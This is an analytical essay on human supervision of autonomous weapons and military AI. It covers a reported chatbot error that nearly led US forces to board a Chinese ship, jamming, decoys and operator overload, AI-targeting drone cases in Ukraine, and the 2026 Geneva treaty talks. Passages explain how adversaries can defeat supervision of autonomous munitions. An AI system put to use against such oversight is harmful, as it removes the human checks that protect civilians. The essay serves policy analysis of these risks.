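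An officer's habits can become dangerous when the enemy changes tactics. Suppose the other side starts using decoys and disguises, and 200 of the next 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong. If the original warning performs as before, it will appear 260 times and be correct 180 times, or 69 per cent. An officer who has learned to dismiss it after months of false alarms will now be dismissing a warning that is usually right. The display would be more useful if it also showed how many recent warnings had proved correct, although someone would have to find out what the munition actually struck.

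### The Chinese ship

People can also pass on a machine's error to others who never see the machine. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence report had circulated that spring, during the war with Iran. The case involved decision support, which is software that informs people's decisions, rather than an autonomous weapon.

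Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error.

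CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

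Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the episode appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. Keating notes that nobody has published exactly how the analyst used the chatbot, so this is plausible but unproven. The analyst may have checked the answer, but badly. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question or report where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

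The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the standard format removed the visible signs that the answer came from a chatbot and made it look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. Military readers are used to relying on such documents. Several officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying AI output, and sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny (Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*).

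Telling people that a system makes mistakes does not always make them check it. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that better data and interpretable models cannot secure the right level of trust unless armed forces also change their training, culture and command structures.

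Some checks can be built into the process. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, the software company Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. For the ship, it might have been enough simply to add a line saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and from which documents. Every later reader would then have had a reason to look at the manifest before any aircraft took off.

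## Whether supervision survives jamming, speed and an adversary

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could still reach the forces involved and had time to reread the intelligence, but a supervisor in combat may have neither advantage. To correct an autonomous weapon in flight, the supervisor needs a working link to it, enough time to judge each strike, and few enough weapons to give each one proper attention, and an enemy can interfere with all three.

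### Losing the link

Jammers can drown out a radio signal and hills can block it. An enemy can also attack the operators. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief describes one brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and another that lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. An officer who keeps transmitting to supervise a munition may help the enemy find the ground station. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cable limits their range.

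Designers have to decide what the weapon does when the link fails. If the loitering munition goes on attacking, an enemy can remove the officer's veto by jamming the link. If it breaks off, the enemy can stop the attack the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives this second risk as one reason for building weapons that keep fighting on their own.

One compromise is to let the munition finish an attack on a vehicle that the officer has already confirmed, but not select a new target. Drones in Ukraine already work similarly. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the two sides had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. If jamming begins 2 kilometres from a tank, a munition travelling at 40 metres a second flies the last 50 seconds alone, and the officer cannot cancel the attack if a bus pulls up beside the tank.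 Someone must also identify the tank from outside the jammed area, so the munition can no longer search for targets there.

A partial failure of the link is harder to notice than a complete one. If video still arrives but commands do not get through, the officer may think a strike has been cancelled when it hasn't. The munition could be designed to need new permission every few seconds and to call off the strike if none arrives. This protects the officer's veto, but it also means an enemy could stop a strike by jamming the link.

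### Too little time

Even with a perfect link, an officer who needs 45 seconds to check a target cannot do so during a ten-second countdown. The munition could circle for longer, but a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour would cover 375 metres in those 45 seconds and might reach a village.

Defenders against missiles and drones cannot choose to wait, because the incoming weapon determines how much time they have. *The Cipher Brief* gives the example of Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more military and civilian deaths. This argument is persuasive where a mistaken interception would destroy only an uncrewed aircraft, but less so where friendly pilots are flying, as they were around the Patriot batteries in 2003. It is also a poor argument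 for giving the munition's officer only ten seconds, since the officer can often let a tank go and look for it again.

### Twenty weapons and one officer

Suppose one officer supervises 20 munitions, and each proposes a strike every 10 minutes. The officer then receives a proposal every 30 seconds on average. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, the officer can properly check at most two thirds of the proposals.

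| Munitions | Average gap between proposals | Largest share that can get a 45-second check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 minutes | All |
| 13 | 46 seconds | All, if the officer never pauses |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 67 per cent |
| 40 | 15 seconds | 33 per cent |

In an hour, the 20 munitions propose 120 strikes and the officer can check 80. If the officer is on the loop, the other 40 go ahead unchecked, which endangers people in the target area. If each strike needs approval, the other 40 lapse and the weapons are less useful, unless the officer approves those strikes without checking them.

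Even 13 munitions would be too many in practice, because proposals do not arrive at even intervals. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates of how many drones one person can handle must include the time that drones spend waiting for attention, since those delays could make the system fail. If proposals arrive at random and each check takes s seconds, a standard formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

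wait = ρ × s ÷ [2 × (1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the share of the officer's time spent on checks. The average wait is about 14 seconds with five munitions, 68 seconds with ten (ρ = 0.75) and nearly 15 minutes with 13. In 68 seconds, the tank would drive more than 500 metres.

These numbers seem to conflict with *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), a field study conducted during exercises that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at US Army urban training sites. Single commanders directed more than 100 ground and air vehicles, and in one demanding experiment they were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time, IEEE Spectrum reports. Adams explained in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) that the commanders chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, like a quarterback in American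 football. They did not steer each vehicle. The study shows that one person can direct a hundred machines, but checking each machine's target is much harder.

The average also doesn't show when the overload occurs. Adams said the commanders often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. Three per cent of a three-hour mission is more than five minutes, enough time for the 20 munitions to propose about 11 strikes.

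Sudden increases in swarm size may be particularly difficult for supervisors. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked the colour of the one that vanished. Accuracy changed little when the swarm grew or shrank slightly between clips, but fell when it grew by eight drones at once. The volunteers were not trained operators, and software could easily report a missing drone, so the experiment measures attention more than supervision. Still, it suggests a risk in handing one officer's munitions to another when a ground station is destroyed.

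More staff can solve part of the problem. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and *The Cipher Brief* asks when human validation of so many becomes a fiction. Checking them at 45 seconds each would take 150 hours, or about a working week for four people. The volume alone does not make validation impossible, but the targets may arrive in bursts and some will take much longer to check.

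Software can also sort the proposals. A warning light like the one that flagged 116 strikes in 1,000 would leave the officer about 14 strikes an hour to check, which would take about ten minutes. Errors that triggered no warning would still go through.

An enemy can undo these gains by putting out decoys. If decoys double the number of proposals, the gap falls to 15 seconds and the officer can check only a third of them. Even if the officer recognises every decoy they check, the decoys help the enemy because each check takes 45 seconds away from a real decision.

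### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 describe weapons that nobody could supervise after launch. The first was Matthew Sparkes's *New Scientist* article of 10 June, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (listed by the Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). In it, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described a test from about two years earlier.

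A Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, and then switched to a "Terminator mode". In this mode, an AI model looked for people, vehicles and buildings and attacked them by itself, according to OKO.press's *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026).

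Kokhanovskyy described the drones' lack of a communications link as part of the plan, saying "There is no connection to the drone at all", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Some later accounts give the impression that the drones lost their link, including Homeland Security News Wire's, which said they were "cut off from their communications link". Because the unit gave up live supervision at launch, the test is not evidence of what happens when jamming interrupts supervision.

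The deaths are inferred, because nobody recorded the attacks. The unit sent piloted drones to look afterwards, and they found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian report, says the scene looked much like other places where Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers. The resemblance is evidence that drones killed these soldiers, but not that the drones in the test did, because piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and said the drones were not Aero Center's. OKO.press reports that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) sensibly adds "if true".

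Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off. Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm the target at the final stage, but Kokhanovskyy wants them changed and is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need only two operators to approve the last step. If all 64 needed approval at once and each operator took ten seconds per decision, the last drones would wait more than five minutes.

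### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *The New York Times*, relying on Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators, reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its own target. These sources said operators had sent it to a particular petrol station, where it was to pick the exact point of attack, probably propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

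The case for autonomy combines several observations, some from this drone and some from others like it.

| What investigators reported | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering them | Whether they simply followed a programmed route |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on board | The drone could analyse images in flight | Whether the computer only handled navigation |
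| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by landmarks | Whether it also chose its target |
| Code for recognising objects such as propane tanks | The drone could choose a target of a given type | Whether that code directed the fatal drone's last seconds |

The deaths are established, and so is the type of computer, which Nvidia identified from the newspaper's photographs. But Meduza notes that those photographs showed modules from two other drones, and that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* explains that a missing antenna alone would not prove autonomy, but that a drone on a preset route would not need an Nvidia chip. The terrain images weaken the point about the chip, since matching landmarks also takes computing power. The recognition code is the best evidence, but outsiders know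 about it only from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Their conclusion is plausible and fits all the observations, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

Even with a link and a good display, a supervisor might not have saved anyone. Ukrainian air defence officials say Russia aimed its tests at civilian sites, such as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. If that is right, a supervisor watching live would have seen the drone doing roughly what people had sent it to do. Legibility can help supervisors spare civilians only if the supervisors want to.

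### Behaviour an enemy can foresee

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian experts could examine the code because the data on the drone's computer was unencrypted. Defenders who know that a drone looks for propane tanks can cover the tanks or set out decoys. A weapon that its supervisor can easily predict may be just as predictable to the enemy.

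An enemy who knew the munition's limits could exploit them in the same way. It could park tanks 150 metres from a listed clinic, keep them under cover for the half hour, or set out two decoys and drive the tanks out safely once the munition had used both strikes. The law of war forbids using hospitals as shields, but that does little to stop an enemy willing to break it.

Disclosing a limit does not always help an enemy much. An army can announce that all its munitions have a time limit without revealing how long it is. Disclosing that a weapon will not attack hospitals gives little away, because every army already knows that hospitals are protected. Sometimes a warning is worth giving even though it helps the enemy. Fences around minefields, for example, let civilians see where not to walk, but enemy soldiers can see them too.

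Whether a machine can be legible to one side only is partly a mathematical question. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, imagine a lorry that must deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. An ally can read barcodes that identify the factory, while an enemy sees only that the lorry is loading packages. There are six possible pairs. If the lorry takes both packages from A, the ally knows which pair it is and the enemy still has six possibilities. They score a plan as

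goal difference = (goals the enemy still considers possible − goals the ally still considers possible) ÷ (all goals − 1)

This plan scores (6 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1, the maximum. If the lorry takes one package from each factory, the ally is left with four possible pairs and the score falls to 0.4.

The method works only if the two observers can see different things and the planner knows what each can see. When Kulkarni and colleagues tried it on three more complex planning puzzles, the average scores were only 0.24 to 0.36. They also warn that a machine may have to be less legible to friendly observers to hide more from enemy ones. In the munition's case, the officer's screen shows an encrypted marker that the enemy can't see. Friendly infantry without a screen see only what the enemy sees, so they would need a private signal, and the enemy might capture the device that receives it.

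Encryption hides the contents of a transmission, but not the fact that someone is transmitting. A briefing before release avoids this problem because an officer inside a command post can learn the munition's limits, its likely errors and its rule for a lost link without transmitting. But the briefing cannot cover changes after launch, such as a clinic opening.

### What is left without a link

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control over cyber weapons on five criteria: understanding the system (25 per cent), predicting it (25), overriding it live (30), having time to intervene (10) and auditing its decisions afterwards (10). Applied to the munition, these give a rough estimate of how much control jamming removes. A lost link would rule out override and time to intervene, leaving at most 60 per cent. The weights are only illustrative, and the paper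 found no published survey to support them. A weighted sum also implies that good records can make up for being unable to stop a strike, which people in the target area are unlikely to accept. But understanding, prediction and audit can survive jamming if people prepare for them before launch.

The officer deciding whether to release the munition should therefore expect some of the flight to be unsupervised. In the warning-light example, live supervision cut wrong strikes from 20 in every 1,000 to about 6. If jamming blocks the link for half the strikes, about 13 in every 1,000 will be wrong, more than twice as many as with a reliable link. The number will be higher if the enemy jams the link when its decoys are out. An officer who learns this from the briefing can shorten the flight, move the box away from the town or keep the munition on the ground.

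Legibility can also help investigators if the record survives. The unit near Bakhmut could not find out what its ten drones had seen or why they attacked, so it could not tell whether they had ignored a surrender. It also learned little to help it judge the next launch. A munition destroys its log when it explodes, so investigators need a copy sent beforehand, a recorder that can withstand the blast, or film of the strike from another drone.

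Designers can use public-key encryption to protect a munition's log if it is captured. The munition encrypts each entry, and only a separate key held at headquarters can decode it. The victims' side could then read the record of a strike only if the army that launched the munition handed over the key. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned what the drone was looking for because nobody had encrypted its computer.

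## Requirements in military policy, technical standards and the Geneva negotiations

Requiring officers to understand an autonomous munition is harder than requiring engineers to fit it with a recorder or officers to attend a briefing before releasing it, because someone must decide what counts as understanding and check whether the officer has it. Armed forces and engineers have still written rules requiring such understanding, and in 2026 states argued in Geneva over whether to agree on one for every army.

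### Four documents compared

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023, is its policy on autonomous weapons. NATO's principles of responsible use, from its 2021 AI strategy, cover military AI in general, as does Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which Britain's defence ministry issued in 2024. IEEE 7001 is a voluntary civilian standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, published by the engineers' association IEEE.

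| Document | Who must understand what | When | How compliance is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators must find the interface "readily understandable" | Before fielding, with new tests after changes | Realistic tests, a legal review and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials |
| NATO principles | AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but the principle does not say to whom | Throughout the system's life | Review, verification and validation by NATO or its members |
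| UK JSP 936 | "Relevant individuals" must appropriately understand systems and their outputs | From design to use | Risk assessments, records and approval by responsible senior officers |
| IEEE 7001 | Users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers each need different information | Before, during or after use, depending on the group | An assessor assigns a level from 0 to 5 for each group |

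The three military documents all rely on the word "appropriate". The American directive applies it to the level of human judgement over the use of force, and the other two apply it to understanding. None of them gives a threshold that an inspector could use to decide whether the munition's officer understood it well enough.

Other clauses in the American directive are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Testers can send the munition towards the edge of its permitted area and see whether it turns back. They can also check the records to see whether a weapon was retested after its software changed. The directive also requires weapons to work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. Testers can check this only in part, because the directive sets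 no acceptable failure rate and nobody can try every deception.

The clause about interfaces could be made testable with a little work. An examiner might give 30 trained officers a set of situations, such as a lost radio link or a sudden jump in the satellite position, and ask what the munition will do next. If all 30 answered correctly, the examiner could conclude with the usual 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 9.5 per cent of such officers would fail, using the same arithmetic as for flights without a violation. The directive does not require such an exam.

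NATO's principle on understanding would be the hardest to enforce because it does not specify who must have that understanding. Its principle on reliability is more concrete because it requires each application to have an explicit, well-defined use, and an inspector can ask to see the definition. JSP 936 makes named officers responsible for AI in their parts of the defence ministry, and an auditor can confirm that these officers have been appointed and have approved a system. A signature helps investigators establish who accepted the risk, but it does not show that the signer understood it.

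IEEE 7001 comes closest to a scale for measuring transparency. A system reaches the first level for users if it has a user manual covering its general principles and example scenarios, and the second if users can rehearse with interactive training. The third level requires a function that explains on request what the system has just done, and the fourth a function that tells users what it would do in a given situation. The fifth requires continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs. The fourth level would suit the munition best, because the officer could ask before release what it would do if the link failed.

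An assessor can confirm that such a function exists, but this does not show that its answers are accurate or that officers who use it cancel more of the strikes they should cancel. In the experiment with New York flat prices, people who could see a model's workings predicted its output better but noticed fewer of its large errors. The standard also leaves it to a buyer or regulator to decide which level a particular system needs.

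None of these documents gives other states or the victims of a strike a right to check anything. A common rule could give them that right only if states agreed to it, which is a matter for the Geneva negotiations.

### The draft without the four terms

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, in separate protocols. In 2023 its parties told their expert group to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the talks and kept revising a single draft.

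The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) calls on states to test a weapon, simulate its use realistically, and train commanders and operators, to ensure that its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". States should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias.

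The sentence about understanding lists methods after "are understood by", where a reader would expect a list of people. The training clause partly makes up for this, but a state could test a weapon thoroughly, give its officers a short course and claim to have complied, even if the officers had not learned where the weapon fails.

This version did not use the words predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability, but it included some of their substance. The draft prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It listed limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, almost the same constraints as those on the loitering munition. It did not allow a weapon to make significant changes to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use. The draft was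 weakest on traceability, because it required states to investigate incidents that might have broken the law but not to keep the records an investigation would need.

Most of the measures on testing, training and interfaces used the word "should". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which separated the measures on reviews, testing and bias from binding duties.

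The chair restored the four terms in the version of 5 June 2026. They appeared first in paragraph 39(c) and later in 40(c). In August the chair proposed deleting "adequately" from the clause because some delegations found the word ambiguous. The chair also proposed requiring a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable.

Delegates debated the result on 2 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial, machine-generated transcript of that morning, so some words may be wrong. Under the clause as delegates quoted it, states should ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. The clause would not have bound any state, but its supporters wanted it in writing so that, as Ireland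 put it, "our successors can carry them forward".

### Pakistan's case for four separate terms

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause. Another paragraph of the draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would be lawful. This requires predictability, because people must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and reliability, because their assessment is meaningful only if the weapon consistently behaves as anticipated. Further paragraphs required states to hold individuals accountable and to investigate possible violations. Pakistan argued that states could do neither after a strike unless designers had built in traceability and explainability. The ICRC agreed and called the four terms "bridging concepts" between the general rules and their application.

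The argument is strongest for predictability. An officer who cannot foresee what might trigger the munition has no basis for judging the strike. The argument is also strong for traceability. For example, the record of what the ten drones near Bakhmut attacked is missing.

Reliability adds less to predictability than Pakistan claimed, because reliability defined as consistent behaviour is nearly the same thing. A munition that drifts north in every strong wind is consistent in this sense. The officer also needs a measure of how often the munition does its job properly, which is the more usual meaning of reliability.

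The case for explainability is the weakest of the four. Suppose the munition destroys a bus in a snow-covered village. Its log records the classifier version, the label it gave the bus and its confidence in that label, and the briefing record shows that the officer knew nobody had tested that version in snow. Investigators can judge the officer's decision from these records without knowing why the network classified the bus as a tank. They would need an explanation of the error to repair the fault or to decide whether the developers had been careless.

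Italy gave a different reason to keep explainability, that people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can find its biases. Testers can also find many biases without this understanding, by measuring error rates for each type of vehicle, so an explanation is most useful for showing them where to look.

### Whether the law already requires understanding

The United States objected to the whole paragraph, saying there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because no such norm exists in IHL. It offered to work with some of the terms if the text tied them to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Under its own version, states would test a weapon's reliability so that its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "can be understood" and the weapon can be used in compliance with those rules.

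This seems accurate as a description of treaty law. An officer who understands the munition perfectly can still use it to commit a crime, and one who knows little about its classifier can use it lawfully over an empty desert. If the aim is lawful attacks, understanding matters to the extent that it helps an attacker comply. Defenders of tested reliability make a similar argument.

Israel went further, objecting to the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. Its delegation said that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not make a weapon's lawfulness depend on whether its effects can be anticipated, since unexpected things often happen in battle. Israel is right about surprises, since a commander does not break the law just because a refugee convoy appears unexpectedly. But an attacker cannot estimate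 the expected harm from a weapon whose behaviour gives no basis for an estimate. Researchers from Utrecht University called predictability "an implicit operational necessity" for this reason, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. The rules on precautions and proportionality never mention predictability, but they assume that people can foresee the effects of an attack.

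Even if the law contains no duty to understand weapons, states can create one. Ireland called international humanitarian law "a floor, not a ceiling". Both Ireland and the ICRC pointed to the convention's protocol on mines, which restates general rules and adds specific ones, including engineering requirements.

The 1996 version of that protocol is a good model for a clause that someone can check. Scattered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves, and no more than 10 per cent may fail to do so within 30 days. A backup must then disable the rest, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. To support the second figure by trials alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, testers would need to test 2,995 mines without a failure. The United States and Russia are both parties to the protocol, so neither can object in principle to technical standards that go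 beyond the general law. The comparison is less helpful for a classifier, because a mine's timer runs much the same in most places, whereas the share of buses that the munition misclassifies as tanks depends on the place, the weather and the enemy.

The United States imposes requirements on its own forces that it refuses, in Geneva, to call international law. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and the department's principles for AI include traceability. The two positions are consistent, but the domestic policy makes it harder to argue that nobody could apply such rules.

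### Words without an agreed meaning

Russia said it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. It was ready to help define the terms, but could not accept mentioning them without definitions. The United Arab Emirates supported "an appropriate level" of predictability and reliability, but warned against treating terms that had no shared definition as absolute technical requirements. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable", but had reservations about traceability and explainability because it did not know what they would mean for a weapon's design.

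The debate gave this objection some support. The British delegation pointed out that "traceable" in technical use means that a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, and does not generally mean that a weapon can be traced back to an accountable decision-maker. India proposed tracing and record-keeping for a third purpose, to stop weapons from reaching terrorists, so a state that promised traceability could mean any of the three.

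The lack of a definition was a reason to write one, and several were available. NATO's members, including the United States and Turkey, had adopted a principle called "explainability and traceability" in 2021. Norway added that no group can settle every interpretation of a concept and that these were only starting points for later work.

China asked the group to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", but not "reliable", because it wanted the text to respect differences between countries and avoid interfering in their domestic affairs. Since states design and test weapons at home, this reasoning would count against almost any common standard for weapons, including those in the mine protocol, to which China is a party.

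Britain also proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable "to those making decisions over the development and use of the system". This was more useful than its criticism of one word because it specified who must receive the explanation, which the December draft had not done. An examiner could then, for example, require an engineer to show which conditions raise the classifier's error rate, but require the officer only to know and recognise those conditions.

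Britain also suggested dropping "traceable", arguing that explainability largely covers it. It does not in the case of a munition, because the blast destroys the computer and the explanation stored on it. An officer can receive a clear explanation before the strike and investigators can still have nothing to examine afterwards.

The Utrecht researchers, who also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed avoiding the labels and putting their substance into other paragraphs. They found that the draft covered predictability in its ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, reliability in its clauses on testing and data, and explainability wherever it said that people must understand a weapon. It barely covered traceability, so they drafted a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, from which they could later reconstruct how a weapon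 had functioned. This was the easiest of the day's proposals to check, because a reviewer can see whether a log exists after a strike and try to reconstruct the flight from it.

### What "adequately" would have solved

Turkey objected to the missing qualifier and asked the chair to restore "adequately" or a similar word. "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems," its delegate said, and someone reading the unqualified text literally might demand a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including one that people operate.

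Testing cannot show that a weapon will never behave unexpectedly. Norway replied to this objection that a reader in good faith would not take "predictable" to mean certain. Both points are right, but some governments will read a treaty for ways to avoid its obligations, and they can easily ignore a standard that nobody can meet.

However, "learning systems" could mean systems that stop learning before they are used or systems that keep learning in battle. A modest qualifier is reasonable for a weapon like the munition, whose classifier does not change in flight. If a weapon keeps learning in battle, the difficulty of predicting its behaviour may be a reason not to use it, as the ICRC argues, and a poor reason to relax the rule.

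France wanted "adequately" before "predictable, explainable and traceable", noting that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary when a weapon uses machine learning. Singapore and Japan agreed. Britain and Israel preferred or accepted "sufficiently", though Israel wanted it only for predictability and reliability. Only Australia tied the qualifier to a purpose, saying that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within the law.

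The qualifier makes sense given that purpose, because a test record that is adequate for judging an attack over a nearly empty desert can be inadequate for judging one over a town.

Under every version of the text, the state that wanted to use the weapon would decide what is adequate. A stricter clause could require each state to set, before testing, the highest error rate it would accept in stated conditions, and to keep the test results. A reviewer could then find that a state had exceeded its own limit. A state could still choose a lax limit, but there would be a record of that choice.

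The word "adequately" addressed Turkey's complaint, but not Russia's objection that traceability was undefined or the United States' objection that explainability was not connected to the law of attack. China objected to including most of the words. Because the group decides by consensus, any one of these objections could block the clause.

### The last two days

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, the chair, in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, it kept the four disputed terms and clarified what each required. He had also made what the transcript records as "a small amendment" to the sentence about understanding. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, states would instead ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects *can be* understood. The American delegation had proposed the same two words the day before.

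The first reactions suggested the terms might survive. South Korea said the group was "actually there". Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions, as did Brazil and Belgium. The United States said most of the remaining work concerned stating the law accurately, and Russia wanted further fine-tuning.

The parties did their final bargaining in informal meetings. On Friday, the chair suspended the formal session, stopped the clock, and asked the parties to meet again at 7.30 that evening. This probably explains why official accounts date the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reports that all 128 parties to the convention reached consensus.

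The adopted report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but does not say who demanded the deletion of these terms. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

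### What the adopted report kept

In den Bosch summarised the report at a meeting to prepare for the November conference. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, records the chair as saying that a range of measures to reduce risk rest on one requirement, that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood" in different circumstances. The report also affirms that control and human judgement are necessary for complying with the law, and that states cannot transfer accountability to machines. Delegations' statements at the same meeting make it possible to trace the main provisions on understanding and foresight from one version to the next.

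| Provision | December 2025 | Early September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon's effects | Effects "are understood" | Effects "can be understood" | Effects "can be understood" |
| The four terms | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Present | Present | Absent |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | Present | Present | Absent |
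| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Present | Present | Absent |

Brazil told the meeting that all earlier versions of the draft had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December version had none of these references. It did ban weapons with unforeseeable effects, and the Utrecht researchers had found the substance of predictability in that ban. Now that both the word "predictability" and the ban are gone, little remains of the idea except the phrase "anticipated effects".

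Changing "are understood" to "can be understood" shifts the requirement from people to the weapon and its documents. Under the old wording, an examiner could question the officer who is about to release the munition and find that the requirement has not been met. A thousand-page file that an expert could follow might satisfy the new wording, even if the officer had never opened it. The new wording has the advantage that a state can test whether the requirement is met before buying the weapon, by training a sample of officers and seeing whether they learn to predict what it will do. But the officers who pass that test may not be the ones on duty when the army uses the weapon.

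The loss of review after modification matters most for software. The draft required a new review only if a change had a "substantial impact", and New Zealand had pointed out that it may take a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. A new version of the munition's classifier could look like routine maintenance but double the number of buses it accepts as targets. The United States had proposed its own wording for this clause and later listed modifications among the subjects on which the group needed more time, so this disagreement may be narrower than the one over the four terms.

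The United Nations transcript of Friday evening's session, hours before the adoption, shows Turkey still referring to a clause on mission parameters. France and Norway later listed limits on changing such parameters among the missing elements. This may be the most serious omission for the munition's officer, because knowing the limits before release is little use if the software can alter them in flight.

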